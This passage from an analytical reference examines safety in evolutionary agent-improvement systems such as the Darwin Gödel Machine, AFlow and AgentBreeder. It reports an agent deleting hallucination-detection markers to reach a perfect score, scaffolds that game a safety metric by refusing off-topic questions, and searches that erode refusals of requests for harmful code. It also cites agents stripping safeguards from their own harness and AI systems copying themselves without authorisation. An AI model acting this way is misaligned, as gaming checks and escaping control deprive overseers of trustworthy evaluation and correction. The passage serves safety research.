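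Reading a variant's lineage can show when and how an exploit entered. Sakana AI says its researchers caught the removal of the markers quickly because the DGM records every change. This works best when a change is small and the reader knows what to look for. The change in agent 114 was short, and the agent's perfect score gave a reason to examine it. Reading the code of hundreds of agents, each with thousands of lines, would be much slower, and a harmful change that looks like tidying is easy to miss.

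Extraordinary scores exposed several of the known cases. The cache programs matched a model that discarded nothing, and Vesper's searches recorded scores billions of times higher than any real packing could reach. An exploit that raised a coding agent's score from 47% to 50% would not look suspicious. Small exploits like this could be more common than the published cases suggest, and none of these studies measured how many their checks missed.

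## What selection does to traits nobody scored

A search can damage an agent even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, because the agent may lose a trait that the evaluator never measures. For example, coding benchmarks don't normally include requests for malware, so an agent that stops refusing them will score the same as before.

The argument that evolution erodes such traits has three steps, and each one needs certain conditions to hold:

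1. **Selection acts only on the score.** The trait must not help the score even indirectly. Nobody scores an agent for careful testing on SWE-bench, but careless agents fail more tasks, so selection protects the habit anyway. Refusing harmful requests has no such protection if the tasks never include any.
2. **The trait weakens, either by chance or because it costs points.** For chance to erode it, edits must damage the trait more often than they restore it. For selection to remove it, the trait must lower the score, as a cautious prompt would if it made the model refuse harmless tasks.
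3. **Children inherit the loss.** The weights don't change, so the trait must depend at least partly on the scaffold. A model trained to refuse keeps that training, but a different prompt or workflow can change how often it refuses.

Chance alone removes unscored traits slowly. Suppose a scaffold contains a line about refusing harmful requests, and each edit has a 2% chance of deleting it. The line would have an 89% chance of surviving six edits, the number that led to the DGM's best agent, and a 45% chance of surviving 40.

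Selection can be faster. If deleting the line raised an agent's score from 45% to 50%, the DGM's rule would make that agent about a third more likely to be the next parent than an otherwise identical agent that kept the line.

A trait can also weaken as a side effect of a useful change. The DGM's best agent rejects empty patches and tries again. If the model refused a harmful request by leaving the code unchanged, the agent would treat the refusal as a failed attempt and prompt the model again.

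Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically easier to reverse than weight changes. An archive of earlier agents makes reversal easier still, but someone first has to notice that a trait has been lost.

### A workflow that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals before and after a search. They ran AFlow, the tree search over workflows, for 20 rounds on HumanEval's short programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then tested the original one-step workflow and the best evolved one on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code.

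| Workflow | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Evolved | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Evolved, with a safety instruction added | 13.1% | 77.5% |

In the seemingly harmless evolved workflow, the model writes three solutions independently, and another step chooses among them. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed but more harmful answer. In one example, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety at this step recovered only a quarter of the lost refusals.

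Making three attempts may explain much of the drop. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. But the match could be a coincidence, because a model's answers to the same request tend to be similar, especially at the low temperature used in this test.

The same workflow would presumably have caused the same problem if a person had designed it by hand. The search's role was to select the design for its coding score, which didn't penalize the lost refusals. This is good evidence that the loss can happen, but one workflow from one search can't show how often it does.

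Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write tools, save them and reuse them. Each of 25 cases began with a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The next task was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive containing a path that leads outside the folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the risky task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Slightly more than half of these failures came from insecure tools, and the rest from using a sound tool unsafely.

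In another test, researchers hid malicious code in GitHub projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. Six models refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the 371 samples. Refusals rose to about 69% for the two models with reported results when they were told to check for safety first.

These tool results show that an agent can store unsafe code and reuse it later. They are weak evidence that evolution erodes safety, because they include no score from before the agents began saving tools and no selection among variants. The models may have been poor at security from the start.

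### AgentBreeder: safety rewarded, ignored or penalised

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran similar searches with three different attitudes to safety. Their system extends Meta Agent Search to scaffolds in which several agents work together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the scaffolds, GPT-4o mini runs inside them, and the search starts from seven hand-designed seeds. One generation works as follows:

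1. The system scores each new scaffold on a capability benchmark and, unless the search ignores safety, on a safety benchmark.
2. An embedding model turns each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers, and the system groups similar scaffolds into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, the system finds the Pareto front, as GEPA does, but for capability and safety instead of individual examples. If the search ignores safety, this is just the most capable scaffold.
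4. Claude mutates one of these scaffolds or combines two, and repeats this until there are ten new scaffolds.

The safety benchmark, SaladData, contains harmful questions reworded to get past a model's refusals. A language model judges the answers using yes/no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

The table shows results on held-out questions. For the searches that rewarded or penalised safety, it shows results for the scaffold with the best combination of scores. The share of safe answers in the last row is 100% minus the reported share of unsafe answers.

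| Safety in the search | Capability test | Best seed's capability | Evolved capability | Safe answers, seeds | Safe answers, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 18.0–40.8% | 86.0% |
| Rewarded | MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 18.0–40.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewarded | GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 18.0–40.8% | 49.2% |
| Ignored | DROP | 70.4 | 72.3 | 17.8–55.6% | 39.4% |
| Ignored | MMLU | 82.6 | 82.4 | 17.8–55.6% | 58.0% |
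| Ignored | GPQA | 39.4 | 41.2 | 17.8–55.6% | 43.8% |
| Penalised | DROP | 74.9 | 67.7 | 23.2–53.6% | 18.4% |

The searches that ignored safety test the argument most directly, and they don't show the predicted loss, since their scaffolds were about as safe as the seeds or safer. Three scaffolds from the original Meta Agent Search, also selected only for capability, gave safe answers 57.0% to 76.4% of the time. Six scaffolds are too few to rule out a gradual decline, and the seeds were not very safe. But the results show that an unscored trait can improve as well as weaken.

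Rewarding safety had a much larger effect. The paper reports an average improvement of 79.4% relative to the safest seed, based on three gains of 45, 44 and 8 percentage points. Rosser and Foerster also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but the safe scaffold on DROP scored 16 points below the best seed. Another scaffold from that search scored 79.0 on DROP, but only 46.4% of its answers were safe.

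Penalising safety produced a scaffold that gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the least safe seed. Each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the difference only weakly supports the claim that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find. The most capable scaffold in the same search gave safe answers 74.0% of the time, more than any seed, so high capability did not require unsafe behaviour.

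Even the seeds' scores should be treated with some caution. A seed that assigns roles to its agents gave safe answers 18.0% of the time in one experiment and 53.6% in another, a difference much larger than the stated margins of error.

### Whether to put safety into the score

Zhang and colleagues report finding no harmful changes in the DGM's agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because coding benchmarks would not reveal a growing willingness to write malware. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out important traits, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. They suggest directing self-improvement towards safety as well.

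Robeyns and colleagues similarly suggest adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks, so that each agent is checked before it can make the next edits.

AgentBreeder shows both the promise of this idea and its main weakness. One scaffold in the GPQA search gave safe answers 95.2% of the time but scored 49.6% on a helpfulness test, compared with about 86% for the seeds. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could game the safety score by refusing any question outside their subject, so they excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones. Similarly, the DGM agent that removed the markers for detecting invented tool calls came from a search meant to fix the problem of invented tool calls.

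A safety score therefore needs a second test that penalises blanket refusal. How the search combines safety with capability also matters. If SICA's utility gave safety a weight of 0.25 alongside the 0.5 for accuracy, a version that lost 10 points of safety but gained six points of accuracy could still score higher overall.

A minimum safety score would prevent this trade. But if the minimum were set two points below each parent's score, safety could fall by 20 points over ten generations. Setting it relative to the original agent's score would avoid that.

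Some protections don't need to be part of the score. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its own harness. It recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing evolved code before use. This approach works well for a limit on network access, but it is harder to protect the agent's tendency to refuse this way, because that tendency depends on how the editable prompts and workflow use the model.

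### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these searches, people choose the test that variants must do well on and control which ones reproduce, as they do with crops and livestock. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, calls this a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and variants can spread whether or not anyone wants them to.

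The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, an example from the paper it covers. Tom Ray designed Tierra more than 30 years ago as a digital world where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Nobody set them a goal. Some programs evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby programs. Nobody had selected for parasitism, but it helped the parasites spread.

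*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that even breeding may be riskier with AI. Larger fruit or more milk doesn't help a plant or animal escape human control. But according to a figure caption in the paper, breeders of AI will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. This goes further than the argument about unscored traits, because the risk comes from the scored trait itself.

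The systems in this reference all fit the breeder scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction will be difficult to regulate without something measurable, and they list five properties to check. The DGM has several of them:

| Property | In the DGM |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies | Partly, since agents write their children's code but a fixed program starts each round |
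| Passes on changes | Yes, through the agent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes, by editing that code |
| Faces selection | Yes, from benchmarks that people chose |
| Has access to its environment | Limited, since it can run commands but only in a sandbox |

In preliminary trials, Hyperagents changed the rule for choosing parents, which is one of the breeder's decisions. People still supplied the tasks and the evaluator. Letting agents obtain computers and start copies of themselves would be a larger step. Rana and Singh propose banning both activities unless people supervise them, and recording each system's lineage.

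### How far the biological analogy holds

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that current AI is closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one. He and Simon Friederich argued earlier that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent designers take more control of it. Designers can select for obedience and non-aggression, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous, but thinks this is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest.

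This is a strong objection to treating the DGM as an early wild species, but a less convincing answer to the problem of unscored traits. Domestication produces docile animals only if breeders select for docility or a trait correlated with it. Most of the searches described here select for benchmark scores and rely on the model's training for obedience.

That training is also where the analogy is weakest. Mutations can affect any part of an animal's genome, but a frozen model's weights never vary, and they contain much of what makes it refuse harmful requests. A language model also writes the mutations, so it may preserve a safety instruction that random changes would destroy. These differences should slow the loss of safety, but the AFlow result shows they don't always prevent it.

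Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can still go wrong because people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and limited testing can miss rare disasters. For example, a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has a 2% chance of showing up in 200 tests. They also argue that the risk is serious enough to justify regulation before it is certain.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. The DGM does not reward such copying, because copying is not a factor in its rule for choosing parents.
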